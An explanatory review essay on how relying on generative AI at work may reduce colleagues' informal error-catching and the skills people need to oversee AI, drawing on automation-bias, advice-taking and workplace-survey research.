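# How workplace reliance on AI affects peer error-catching and human oversight

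## What colleagues check, and how AI use might weaken it

People at work catch many of each other's mistakes. Some of this peer error-catching happens in formal review, and some happens when one person asks a question and a colleague notices that something is wrong. Staff can now take their questions to generative AI, software that produces text and code on request. Researchers in management, medicine, computing and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have begun to ask what an organisation loses when staff do this, and whether they remain able to check the AI's work.

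Suppose an analyst at an education ministry is estimating the cost of next year's school funding. Her pupil total looks a little low, so she asks the colleague at the next desk whether a fall of that size is plausible. He might say that it is, since pupil numbers are falling nationally. He might also ask, unprompted, why she is using a dataset that still lists a council about to be replaced by two new ones, when her code looks for the new ones. Either she would learn to check for boundary changes before running the calculation, or he would learn that a file his own team relies on is out of date.

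If she asks an AI model instead, she will probably get the answer. A current model could well point out the mismatch too if she gives it both the file and the code. It is less likely to do so if she types only her original question, because the problem is in something she did not think to mention. In either case, her colleague learns nothing because he never hears the question.

Wyman (2023), in *Independent review to assess the error made*, examined how England's Department for Education miscalculated its provisional school funding for 2024-25. Officials multiplied a funding rate per pupil by the forecast number of pupils in each local authority, then compared the national total with the budget. The February 2023 forecast still listed Cumbria, which two new authorities were due to replace that April. The code was already set up for the new authorities, so it counted no pupils from the area.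 This understated costs by £370 million, or 0.62%. Officials expected pupil numbers to fall, so the low total alarmed nobody. They ran the calculation a second time but assumed the same inputs were correct.

Wyman's account does not involve AI, and it gives only mixed support for informal conversation between colleagues. People knew that the forecast still used Cumbria. Wyman thinks they gave this too little weight partly because the request for the data had been so informal, and he recommends that even close colleagues ask for data as precisely as they would ask an outside party. He also thinks that officials should have avoided the error if they had taken their chances to sense-check the figures.

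Research on workplace advice gives some support to the idea that a colleague's reply contains more than an answer. *More Than an Answer*, a study of how people get information from each other at work, found that they receive five things: solutions, referrals to other people or sources, reformulation of the problem, validation of their thinking, and legitimation. The question about the dataset is a reformulation. What people received depended on their own expertise, the expertise of the person they asked, and their relationship with that person, so only some colleagues give the unrequested correction, and only to some askers.

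### Formal review and informal checking

Formal review has rules about who checks what. For example, programmers read a proposed change to shared software before it is added, a second radiologist reads the same scan, and a manager signs off a report. In *The AQuA Book* (2025), the Government Analysis Function's guidance for UK government analysts, the analyst does the work and tests it. An assurer, who must always be a different person, reviews those tests, runs more where needed and reports errors back. An approver then scrutinises the work of both. Analysts are to keep logs of data, assumptions and decisions, and records of the checks they completed.

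A formal checking system covers only the work its rules specify. At the Department for Education, the stricter checks applied to figures that the department would publish, so they did not cover the faulty calculation, which was an internal step. Informal checking can happen whenever one person shows work to another, but nobody has to do it and usually nobody writes it down.

Doctors call the informal kind a "curbside" consultation, in which a doctor asks a specialist a question and the specialist answers without seeing the patient. *Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice* recounts a New York case in which a resident physician said that a neurologist had advised against further tests for a patient with a headache. The patient died of an undiagnosed brain haemorrhage. The neurologist did not remember the conversation, no record of it existed, and the jury awarded the family $44 million.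 This case is extreme, and doctors may record more of these consultations than the name suggests. In *From Hallway Chats to Best Practice*, a survey of doctors at one American teaching hospital (Gwiazdon and Stead, 2026), 62% of the internists and 74% of the infectious disease specialists said that such advice often went into the patient's record. However, fewer than a quarter of the doctors approached replied, and most workplaces have no equivalent of a medical record.

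Caught errors leave even less of a record. Westbrook, Li and colleagues, in *What are incident reports telling us?*, audited 3,291 patient records at two Sydney hospitals and found 539 serious prescribing errors that were likely to harm a patient. Staff had detected 118 of them and filed incident reports for about seven. The auditors could count only catches that left some trace in the patient's record, so the true number may be higher. Still, by this count staff missed 78% of the serious errors, which is a reason not to idealise colleagues' checking. If AI use led staff to stop catching each other's mistakes in conversation, their organisation would see little change in its own records.

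### Oversight and the skills behind it

Human oversight means people monitoring, checking, correcting or stopping an AI system's work. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and requires organisations to assign it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) that the Act does not specify how those people stay competent once AI does the routine work. They define verification capacity as people's ability to detect a specified error without the automated checker. This capacity is specific to each task, so headcount is a poor measure of it. A department may have dozens of people who would spot an arithmetic error but nobody who would notice that a council named in a document has been abolished.

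Part of this ability is tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully write down, and which they learn mostly by working with those who have it. The colleague who distrusts the February file may be remembering what happened the last time two councils merged rather than following a rule.

Recent medical writing has two terms for how people come to lack such skill. Deskilling is losing a skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because AI did the work through which people normally learn it. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, adds mis-skilling, in which a clinician absorbs the AI's errors into later reasoning. For deskilling, Gan and Gan cite studies of colonoscopy and flying in which people's unaided performance declined with routine use of automation. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, reports that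 there is still no direct evidence of never-skilling in clinical trainees.

People show automation bias, whatever their skill, when they follow an automated aid's wrong advice or miss a problem because the aid did not flag it.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The argument that automation undermines the people who supervise it is more than forty years old. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She began with the designer, who regards operators as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice means monitoring the system and stepping in when it does not run properly.

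Operators need manual skill to take over from an automated system, and that skill fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may control the process like a beginner. Something has probably gone wrong when an operator has to take over, so the job then demands more skill than usual.

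Finding the fault requires knowledge of how the plant behaves. People build this knowledge only by acting and seeing whether the action worked, and they recall quickly what they use often, so Bainbridge expected little from classroom teaching without practice. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. An operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act on an alarm at once doesn't have time to do this.

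Studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Bainbridge added that operators cannot check each of the computer's decisions as it happens, because the plant uses a computer to make certain decisions better than they can. They can only judge whether the outcome seems acceptable. She called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

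Bainbridge argued from earlier studies and ran no experiment of her own, but her account has held up well. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that depend on technology, found that systems had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Not all of her account applies to office work. A plant can get out of control within seconds, whereas an analyst usually has an afternoon to check a doubtful forecast, and Bainbridge thought that people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't rushed. The part about practice applies best. AI agents, which carry out many steps without direct human involvement, bring back some of the time pressure. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe users who face actions and outputs faster than they can meaningfully review them.

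### What generative AI adds

In the plants Bainbridge described, automation took over the task, but an operator who suspected a fault could still call a more experienced colleague. Bainbridge warned, though, that this colleague would be out of practice too. Generative AI can do the task and also answer the questions a worker would have asked a more experienced colleague.

People who ask a colleague for help admit that they do not know something, risk looking less competent and may feel that they owe a favour, according to earlier research reviewed in *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Asking an AI model is attractive because it avoids these drawbacks. In the same paper's experiment, office workers who considered scenarios of working with AI were less inclined to ask colleagues for help.

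When an analyst asks a chatbot instead of a colleague, she and the colleague both lose some practice. She no longer has to explain her work to someone who may object to it, and the colleague loses a chance to judge someone else's work. She also becomes the only person who looks at the answer, so she has to oversee the AI on a point she felt unsure enough to ask about. Mitchell and colleagues note that AI agents blur the line between using a system and overseeing it, and the same is true of chatbots.

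Teams can do without some of these conversations. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that sending routine questions to a model may spare coworkers needless interruptions, and a team could spend the time saved on proper review.

### The chain of claims

The concern that AI use weakens checking is really a series of claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. Staff who use AI put fewer questions to colleagues, including questions that would have led a colleague to look at the work.
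2. Staff believe the model's answers even when those answers are wrong.
3. A colleague would have caught errors that the worker and the model miss between them. This fails where errors are correlated, meaning that the colleague tends to miss the same ones.
4. Formal review does not make up for the loss.
5. Juniors learn to judge work by asking questions and doing routine tasks, and AI use removes enough of both to matter.
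6. Experienced staff lose the skills that they hand over to AI.
7. The organisation does not replace what it loses, and its verification capacity falls below what it needs.

Staff might, for instance, ask colleagues far fewer questions, but only because they no longer need help with spreadsheet formulas. Almost no additional errors would then be missed. Or experienced staff might keep their skills while juniors fail to form them. Checking would then hold up until the experienced staff retired, which is similar to what Bainbridge feared for the plants. Even a general loss of skill can be harmless. Gan and Gan accept that an organisation may need few human checkers in reserve, or none, if a second checking method remains good enough or if the work can safely wait.

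### Three ways a human checker fails

Suppose the ministry does assign a human reviewer to the faulty forecast, and she misses the error. Gan and Gan distinguish three explanations that discussions of oversight often treat as one.

She may not have followed the situation. She knows the funding model well, but she received the file in July and nobody told her the file dated from February. Human factors researchers call such a person out of the loop. She lacks situation awareness, which is an understanding of the current state of whatever she is supervising. An hour with the project's history might restore it.

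A colleague may also know the history and have the skill, but defer to an automated check that has passed the totals. Gan and Gan, summarising earlier research, write that experts show automation bias too, and that training and instructions have not prevented it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical studies, links the related problem of complacency to conditions in which other tasks compete for the operator's attention.

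The remaining possibility is that she can no longer spot the error. She checks the right table with the full background and without relying on an aid, and she sees nothing wrong.

Planted errors can distinguish these cases, unlike error rates from ordinary work with the aid switched on. A reviewer who finds the errors when working alone but misses them when the aid has approved the work is deferring to it. If she misses them alone, on new cases with all the background supplied, she lacks the skill. If she finds them once she has had time to learn the background, she was out of the loop. Gan and Gan propose tests of this kind for deference and lost skill, with and without the automated checker, though their mathematical model covers only lost skill. A single test without the aid cannot distinguish a reviewer who has lost a skill from one who never had it, unless she was also tested years before.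 *AI as Teammate* conjectures that never-skilling is less visible than skill loss, because assessments that assume earlier competence are designed to detect a decline, which a person who never had the skill would not show.

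## How questions move from colleagues to AI

People often keep questions to themselves at work, even when someone nearby could answer them. They have to weigh the benefit of an answer against the drawbacks of asking, which researchers call the help-seeker's dilemma. They risk looking less competent and owing a favour, and they take up a colleague's time. Differences in power and status complicate the choice further, according to research reviewed by Chow and colleagues.

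How hard it is to ask a colleague for help depends heavily on the workplace. In one study that Chow and colleagues cite, a team's norms about helping had more influence than the task or people's self-esteem on whether they asked. Another found that employees sought help sooner when they could ask more anonymously.

The analyst whose pupil total looks a little low expects her colleague to say that it's probably fine, so his answer seems of little use. He is busy, and she already asked him two things yesterday. She might well say nothing to him, whether or not she has an AI model to turn to. Any estimate of what AI takes away should therefore start from the questions people used to ask, which are fewer than they should have asked.

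### What an AI model changes in the decision

A private chatbot avoids most of these drawbacks and is available at any hour. The habit of asking it may also reinforce itself. In a study by Zhai and Qu, cited by Chow and colleagues, people who sought help from AI rather than from colleagues felt more autonomous and less indebted, which led them to seek more help from AI later.

The model also makes a colleague's answer less useful. Once the analyst has read a sensible explanation of falling pupil numbers, her colleague's answer helps only if it adds something, but asking him takes as much effort as before. An AI answer can therefore displace even a better answer from a colleague if it leaves so little doubt that interrupting him no longer seems worthwhile.

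The most valuable thing he might have told her is that her file still lists a council about to disappear. She leaves this out of her reasoning because she doesn't know about the problem. She also has little reason to count the benefit to his team, which relies on the same file. Her choice can therefore make sense for her and still be bad for the ministry.

Asking a colleague for help may even carry more social risk once AI is available. Chow and colleagues suggest that a worker who has already used AI may have to disclose it when she asks, and several studies have found that people think less of colleagues who disclose using AI. Atlassian, a software company, found that employees were less willing to recommend a colleague who had disclosed using AI for a project, even when the work was equally good. Workers may also be expected to answer more questions on their own. After web search became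 common, a website called Let Me Google That For You was built to mock people who asked what they could have looked up, and AI greatly widens the range of questions that invite this reaction. Chow and colleagues offer these added risks as possible explanations and did not test them.

### Asking for a second opinion after using AI

Chow and colleagues recruited 248 full-time office workers in the United States for their experiment through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant read ten short scenarios about an imaginary company, in which they were preparing a presentation due the same day. They had used AI for part of the work in eight scenarios and had not used it in the other two. After each scenario, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they would value, seek and use a particular colleague's feedback on the task. The researchers analysed 2,444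 of these evaluations.

The experiment therefore compared work people had done with AI to work they had done alone, and examined whether they would then involve a second person. They did not have to choose between a colleague and a chatbot. This makes the experiment more relevant to peer error-catching than a count of where questions go first.

On average, participants' intentions to seek help were 0.24 points lower when they had used AI. The size of the drop depended on the task:

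| Task | What the worker needs | Change with AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | New ideas | −0.41 | below 0.001 |
| Proofing | Feedback on the work itself | −0.26 | 0.002 |
| Assurance | Support for her view of the work | −0.17 | 0.219 |
| Search | Information | −0.12 | 0.620 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if AI had no effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant. By that standard, the drops for assurance and search could be due to chance.

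Proofing is the task closest to error-catching. Participants who had used AI to review their work were less inclined to ask a colleague to review it as well. The drop was modest, at a quarter of a point, and average ratings stayed above the middle of the scale for every task, so participants still leaned towards asking. The number of lost checks is hard to estimate because a drop of this size could stop many requests if many people were already close to not asking, but very few if most were firmly committed to asking.

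In the search scenarios without AI, participants had already looked for the information themselves, so a colleague was not their first source with or without AI. The result for search therefore does not mean that factual questions stay with colleagues. Search also had the lowest ratings overall, and one participant said that discussing such things with coworkers doesn't change the outcome much.

Brainstorming had the largest drop. One participant expected better results from the AI than from coworkers. Chow et al. point out that people find it hard to judge whether a set of ideas is good enough, so a polished list can look complete when it isn't.

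Privacy made a larger difference than AI use did on average. Intentions to seek help were 0.31 points lower when participants had used AI privately than when colleagues could see the exchange. Because about half of the AI scenarios described each kind of use, the average drop of 0.24 probably combines a drop of about 0.4 for private use with one of less than 0.1 for visible use. Chow and colleagues note that people in many organisations still mainly use AI privately, which suggests that the average understates the effect there. Participants said that a visible exchange saved them from explaining the problem from scratch and showed that they had already tried. In the scenarios, it also meant that they didn't have to reveal the problem themselves. Real shared workspaces might work less well if people are reluctant to use them.

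Whether the AI had assisted with the task or completed it made no measurable difference, and neither did access to the company's own documents. The experiment therefore gives no clear support for the idea that a model with access to past projects and team files would replace colleagues more fully. However, participants only read a description of such a model and never used it.

Chow and colleagues also report that junior staff scored about 0.5 points lower than managers and conclude that junior staff's relationships are more vulnerable. This conclusion is weaker than the others because the sample included only 21 managers and the comparison used only the scenarios with AI. Junior staff may be less willing to ask for help in general.

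The experiment's main limitation is that it measured what people said they would do in imaginary situations. It also excluded people who distrusted AI or used it less than a few times a week. The paper cites a Gallup figure that about 30% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a week. People who distrust AI are presumably more likely to check its answers with a colleague, so the effect could be smaller among them.

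Research outside the experiment offers some support, though the groups studied are not much like an office team. Chow and colleagues cite a survey of service employees in China in which those who worked more with AI sought less help, apparently because they felt better equipped to do their jobs. Studies of students suggest that access to generative AI can reduce how often they turn to classmates and teachers.

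### What workers report

The most detailed account from a single workplace comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Questions they used to take to colleagues now went to Claude first. One employee reported asking far more questions than before and sending 80–90% of them to Claude. Another depended on the team 80% less but called the remaining 20% crucial. A third disliked how often colleagues now answered a question with "have you asked Claude?"

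These percentages do not show how many fewer questions colleagues now get. Suppose an engineer used to ask colleagues ten questions a week. If she now asks 50 in total and takes 80% to Claude, her colleagues still get ten. If she asks only 20 in total, they get four. The employee who sends 80–90% of questions to Claude could be in either situation. About half of the staff reported that collaboration with their team had not changed, although others said they now worked with Claude more than with any colleague. A senior engineer noticed that junior staff came to them with questions less often.

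Anthropic also describes a "paradox of supervision". Engineers have to supervise Claude to use it well, but relying on it may erode the coding skills they need to supervise it. Bainbridge made a similar argument about plant operators, but here the workers raised the concern about themselves. One said they worried much more about being able to oversee AI safely than about their own skills. Some colleagues were less concerned, and one said lost skills could come back if anyone needed them. These are opinions from interviews, in which Anthropic did not test anyone's skill.

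A security engineer recalled Claude proposing a solution that was clever in a dangerous way, like something a talented junior engineer might suggest. Only someone with experience would have recognised the problem. If a less experienced engineer had asked Claude the same question privately, nobody able to spot the problem might have seen the answer. However, more than half of the engineers surveyed said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work, and they described checking what Claude produced, especially when the stakes were high.

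The sample has weaknesses. Anthropic got 68 responses by posting the survey in internal channels and another 64 by messaging 207 people directly, and it interviewed the first 53 people who responded. Staff with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to take part. Their answers were not anonymous, and they were assessing their employer's product. Anthropic warns that the findings probably don't generalise to other organisations. Newer models have since surpassed the ones its staff were using, so the share of questions that AI can answer has probably grown.

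Broader surveys report the same shift, with less detail. Hale (2026), in *Report warns employees are increasingly asking AI questions they previously have asked*, describes employees asking AI questions they used to ask coworkers. FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers* covers a survey in which 38% of respondents said that newer workers now had fewer natural opportunities to build relationships, because many routine interactions no longer took place. This figure does not measure how many questions moved from colleagues to AI, or which ones. Respondents could agree whether their team now asks AI only about spreadsheet formulas or has stopped asking each other anything. Those who ran the survey cautioned that it did not establish that AI use directly weakens workplace relationships. It showed only that employees associated greater reliance on AI with a change in how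 often they consulted and learned from one another.

Surveys by companies with something to sell deserve less weight. *Workers Are Asking AI Agents Questions Over Their Managers* (Mousicos, 2026) reports one, apparently by the software company Adobe, in which workers were 17 times more likely to ask AI an obvious question than to ask their manager. This fits the help-seeker's dilemma well, since obvious questions are the most embarrassing kind to ask a boss. But many workers would never have asked their manager such a question anyway, so the comparison is weak evidence that managers now hear fewer questions. Fortune (2025) reported that 67% of the top AI users in a survey by Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, said they trusted AI more than they trusted their coworkers, but these users probably include the people who trusted AI most to begin with.

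Gensler, an architecture firm that designs offices, found much less change. According to Meadowlands Media, workers in its 2026 survey spent about 40% of their week working alone, 27% collaborating in person and 13% working with colleagues remotely, almost the same as in the previous two years. Gensler has a commercial interest in people using offices, and workers estimated their own time. Even if the figures are right, workers could be asking colleagues fewer questions without much change in these percentages. An analyst who asks three fewer two-minute questions a day loses half an hour of conversation a week, just over 1% of a 40-hour week.

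### What activity logs show

Logs record what people did, so they don't rely on memory. The largest dataset comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store software and work on it together. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) followed 187,489 developers from July 2022 to July 2024. GitHub's Copilot tool suggests code as a programmer types. GitHub had made it free for people who maintained projects above a cut-off in an internal ranking. The researchers compared developers just above and just below the cut-off, who should otherwise have been similar.

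For developers with free access, coding's share of activity was 5.4 percentage points higher, and project management's share was 10 points lower, from a baseline of about 40%. Project management includes dealing with reported problems and organising reviews. These developers asked fewer people to review changes, assigned fewer problems to others and reviewed fewer changes themselves. They also tended to add code directly rather than through pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone normally reviews before a project accepts them.

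Hoffmann and colleagues also found that these developers worked in projects with 17 fewer peers, against a baseline of 22, a fall of 79%. This figure is based on how many people were active in the same projects, so it doesn't measure how much the developers talked to colleagues. Part of the fall came from developers moving to smaller projects.

In a summary, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy interprets the results to mean that developers with questions turned to Copilot instead of their peers. That is plausible, but the analysis counted activity on GitHub and did not track what developers asked Copilot or discussed elsewhere. Many maintainers were overloaded with requests from strangers, so less project management may have been a relief. Nagle, one of the researchers, cautions in the summary that independent work does not always give better results.

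The size of the effect is also hard to explain. Free access raised the proportion of developers who ever used Copilot by about 6 percentage points, to roughly 16%. If all of those additional users had started with an average amount of project management and given it up entirely, the overall share would have fallen by about 6 points, but Hoffmann and colleagues found a fall of 10 points. Copilot users may have changed how their teammates worked, or projects on either side of the cut-off may have differed in some other way. The direction of the result was the same under several statistical methods, but the 10-point figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

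A randomised trial in ordinary offices found much less change. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, a separate product from GitHub's that works inside email, documents and video meetings. Regular users spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email (31% less), but they replied to about as many email conversations as before, roughly 14 a week, and spent no less time in meetings. The meeting estimate is precise enough that a fall of more than about two minutes a week is unlikely.

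Dillon and colleagues suggest that workers changed what they could change alone, such as how they handled their inbox, but not what they had to coordinate with others. A worker can stop asking colleagues questions without coordinating with anyone, so a large shift in questions could have appeared early, but the trial was not well suited to detecting one. The researchers could not see the content of any message, and their main results do not cover chat or in-person conversations, where people ask many quick questions. Reply counts also measure answering more than asking. The tool was new at the time, and the typical participant had only one close coworker who had it.

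*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper, reports, however, that workers with access to Copilot in the same experiment read other people's documents more often. This gives them more chances to notice colleagues' mistakes, if they read the documents closely.

SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes a more recent laboratory study by Nixon, Choi and colleagues, in which 33 small groups of students discussed by text chat whether to rescue a stranded climber. In 16 groups, an AI model replaced one of the three members. It wrote more than anyone else but contributed the least new information, and the two students became less responsive to each other. This suggests that AI can weaken exchanges between people even when they keep talking to each other. But unlike most colleagues, the students had no shared history and spent about eighteen minutes together.

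### When fewer questions do little harm

Some of the questions that colleagues no longer get were mainly a burden to them. Chow and colleagues cite research on "collaborative overload", in which constant requests for help exhaust the people who receive them. Some Anthropic staff were also glad they no longer had to feel bad about taking up a colleague's time.

AI also answers questions that nobody would have asked a person. If the analyst would never have asked her colleague about the pupil total, a model that suggests looking for boundary changes gives her a check she would otherwise have lacked. The effect is more mixed when AI leads to new work. Anthropic's staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. Colleagues did not lose a chance to review that work, since it would not have existed, but it may now add to what they need to review.

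People who use AI may even help their colleagues more. Chow and colleagues cite research that linked frequent use of AI at work to loneliness, insomnia and heavier drinking, but also to a stronger need for company, which prompted this help. Someone who offers help often sees the other person's work, so this could replace some of the lost checking, but not all of it, because people can only offer help with problems they know about.

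The most favourable interpretation is that AI takes the routine questions and leaves colleagues the ones that need their judgement. Anthropic describes Claude's effect on its own workplace this way. But a worker has to decide whether a question is routine before she knows the answer. At the Department for Education, the low total looked unremarkable because officials already expected pupil numbers to fall. An analyst with the same expectation would probably have considered her question routine and asked the model.

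## Why people accept AI answers, including wrong ones

An analyst who asks an AI model instead of a colleague must decide how much to believe the answer. If she could tell when the model was wrong, losing her colleague's opinion would matter much less. Psychologists were studying how people treat advice from machines long before chatbots existed. The advice in their studies mostly came from simple statistical formulas, and many psychologists thought the main problem was that people trusted it too little.

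### How researchers measure advice-taking

In a typical experiment, participants estimate a number, receive advice and then make a second estimate. Researchers calculate the weight of advice, which is how far participants moved as a fraction of the distance between their first estimate and the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the analyst thinks a new school will need 100 places. A model's estimate is 140, and she settles on 130. She has moved 30 of the 40 places between her estimate and the model's, so the advice has a weight of 30/40, or 0.75. The weight would be 0 if she had kept 100, and 1 if she had switched to 140.

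*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) summarises earlier research on how much weight people should give to advice. Someone who gets advice from one randomly chosen person will generally do best by averaging the two estimates, which means moving halfway towards the advice (a weight of 0.5). People move only about 30–35% of the way, so they tend to give each other's advice too little weight.

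The right weight depends on how good the advice is. A weight of 0.75 is too low if the school needs 140 places, and far too high if the model's figure is for another school. Researchers also can't calculate the weight for a diagnosis or a piece of code, because those answers aren't numbers. For those, they usually count how often people give a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice.

### When people prefer algorithms and when they avoid them

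Logg and colleagues gave people the same advice but told some it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then received advice of 163 pounds, one pound below the actual weight. Those who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved their guesses an average of 45% of the way toward it, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from people. Both labels were accurate, because the researchers had produced the number by averaging earlier participants' guesses.

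Logg and colleagues found similar gaps when people forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and, in a matchmaking experiment, when they predicted how attractive or funny one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). They call this algorithm appreciation. When they asked 119 researchers in their own field to predict the result of the matchmaking experiment, the average prediction was that people would prefer human advice.

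However, participants didn't rely on the algorithm too much. They gave its advice a weight below 0.5, even though the advice averaged many people's guesses and was nearly perfect in the first experiment. Participants in that experiment who moved further towards the advice became more accurate. National security professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on algorithmic advice even less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

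*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people avoided algorithms under different conditions. In one of its five experiments, 361 participants played admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done. Some made 15 practice forecasts and, after each one, saw their own prediction, a statistical model's and the true result. Others saw only the model's results, only their own, or neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus.

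The model was more accurate than people in all five experiments. People's errors were 15–29% larger in predicting students' success and 90–97% larger in ranking American states by number of airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. In most of the experiments, this was true even of participants who had watched it beat the human forecaster. Their confidence in the model fell after they saw it make mistakes, but seeing a person make larger mistakes did not consistently reduce their confidence in that person.

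The two sets of results conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose the human forecaster. People seem to favour an algorithm when they know little about its record and are comparing it with a stranger's judgement. They become less keen once they have seen it err, when the alternative is their own judgement, or when they are experts. The trade magazine Medical Economics describes an analysis in which roughly 75% of studies on the topic found algorithm aversion, most strongly among highly trained people such as doctors.

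Office work often lacks the feedback that produced aversion in these experiments, where participants learned the true answer after every practice forecast. The analyst who accepts a model's explanation for a low pupil total might not discover for months, if ever, that it was wrong, and until she does, the error can't make her more cautious. She may also feel that the answer is partly her own if she has reworded the question twice and edited the reply. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

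### Advice from language models

A language model gives reasons and answers follow-up questions, whereas the algorithms in these experiments supplied only a number. The human advice in Logg and colleagues' experiments came from anonymous strangers, but the analyst's alternative to the model is a colleague whose strengths she knows.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. If this holds more widely, going back to asking colleagues would not stop people from accepting wrong answers. A colleague would still help if he were wrong less often, admitted when he was unsure, or asked to see the file.

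Other recent experiments show that experts can underuse good advice from a model. These experiments compare doctors who have the advice with doctors who don't, so they cannot show whether the same words would persuade more if they came from a colleague. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had 50 physicians work through difficult written cases, some with access to GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with access and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have asked the model poor questions. The trial did not test either explanation.

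In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 28 physicians to diagnose rare blood diseases before and after seeing a model's list of ten possible diagnoses. The list made less experienced physicians more accurate but did not significantly help specialists. When the list omitted the correct diagnosis, physicians often failed to improve, and some did worse than before.

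The older finding about experts therefore seems to partly hold. Experienced people still gain less from a model's correct advice, perhaps because they need it less. The preference for advice labelled as algorithmic is less certain, since the physicians in the experiment Sánchez describes were misled about equally by either label. Neither finding shows how often people catch a model's mistakes.

### Errors of commission and omission

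Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss problems the aid did not flag. The analyst would make an error of commission if, in a briefing, she repeated a model's incorrect claim that falling pupil numbers fully explained the low total. She would make an error of omission if the model's check of her file listed only two misspelt names and she stopped looking, missing the council that was about to disappear.

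Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), measured errors of commission, in which people follow wrong automated advice, among 27 radiologists. Each radiologist rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

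| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The 11 members of the inexperienced group had been interpreting mammograms for five months on average, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging.

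These figures can't be used to predict what happens in a clinic. The researchers simulated the AI by choosing its suggestions themselves, and they made it wrong on 30% of the test images, which Sánchez notes is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. No patient's treatment depended on the ratings, so the radiologists may have taken less care than usual. On the other hand, people who see errors less often may be less prepared for them. The table compares wrong suggestions with right ones, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have rated the same images without the AI.

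A smaller study of brain scans did include readings without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 cases. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 23% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% when they read without AI. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among the most experienced. With 30 readings in each group, this is weak evidence that false marks don't sway experts, but it suggests that Dratsch and colleagues' results for experienced readers may not apply to every task.

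People and models can make the same mistake independently, so it is important to compare answers given with and without AI. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors conducted 260 consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant generated diagnoses during every consultation but displayed them in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave a matching diagnosis 56% of the time, compared with 39% for doctors who couldn't. Only the difference of 17 percentage points could be due to deference, and the study was too small to rule out chance. The assistant also made doctors more likely to include the correct diagnosis among their top three (75%, up from 62%). At least one researcher was affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

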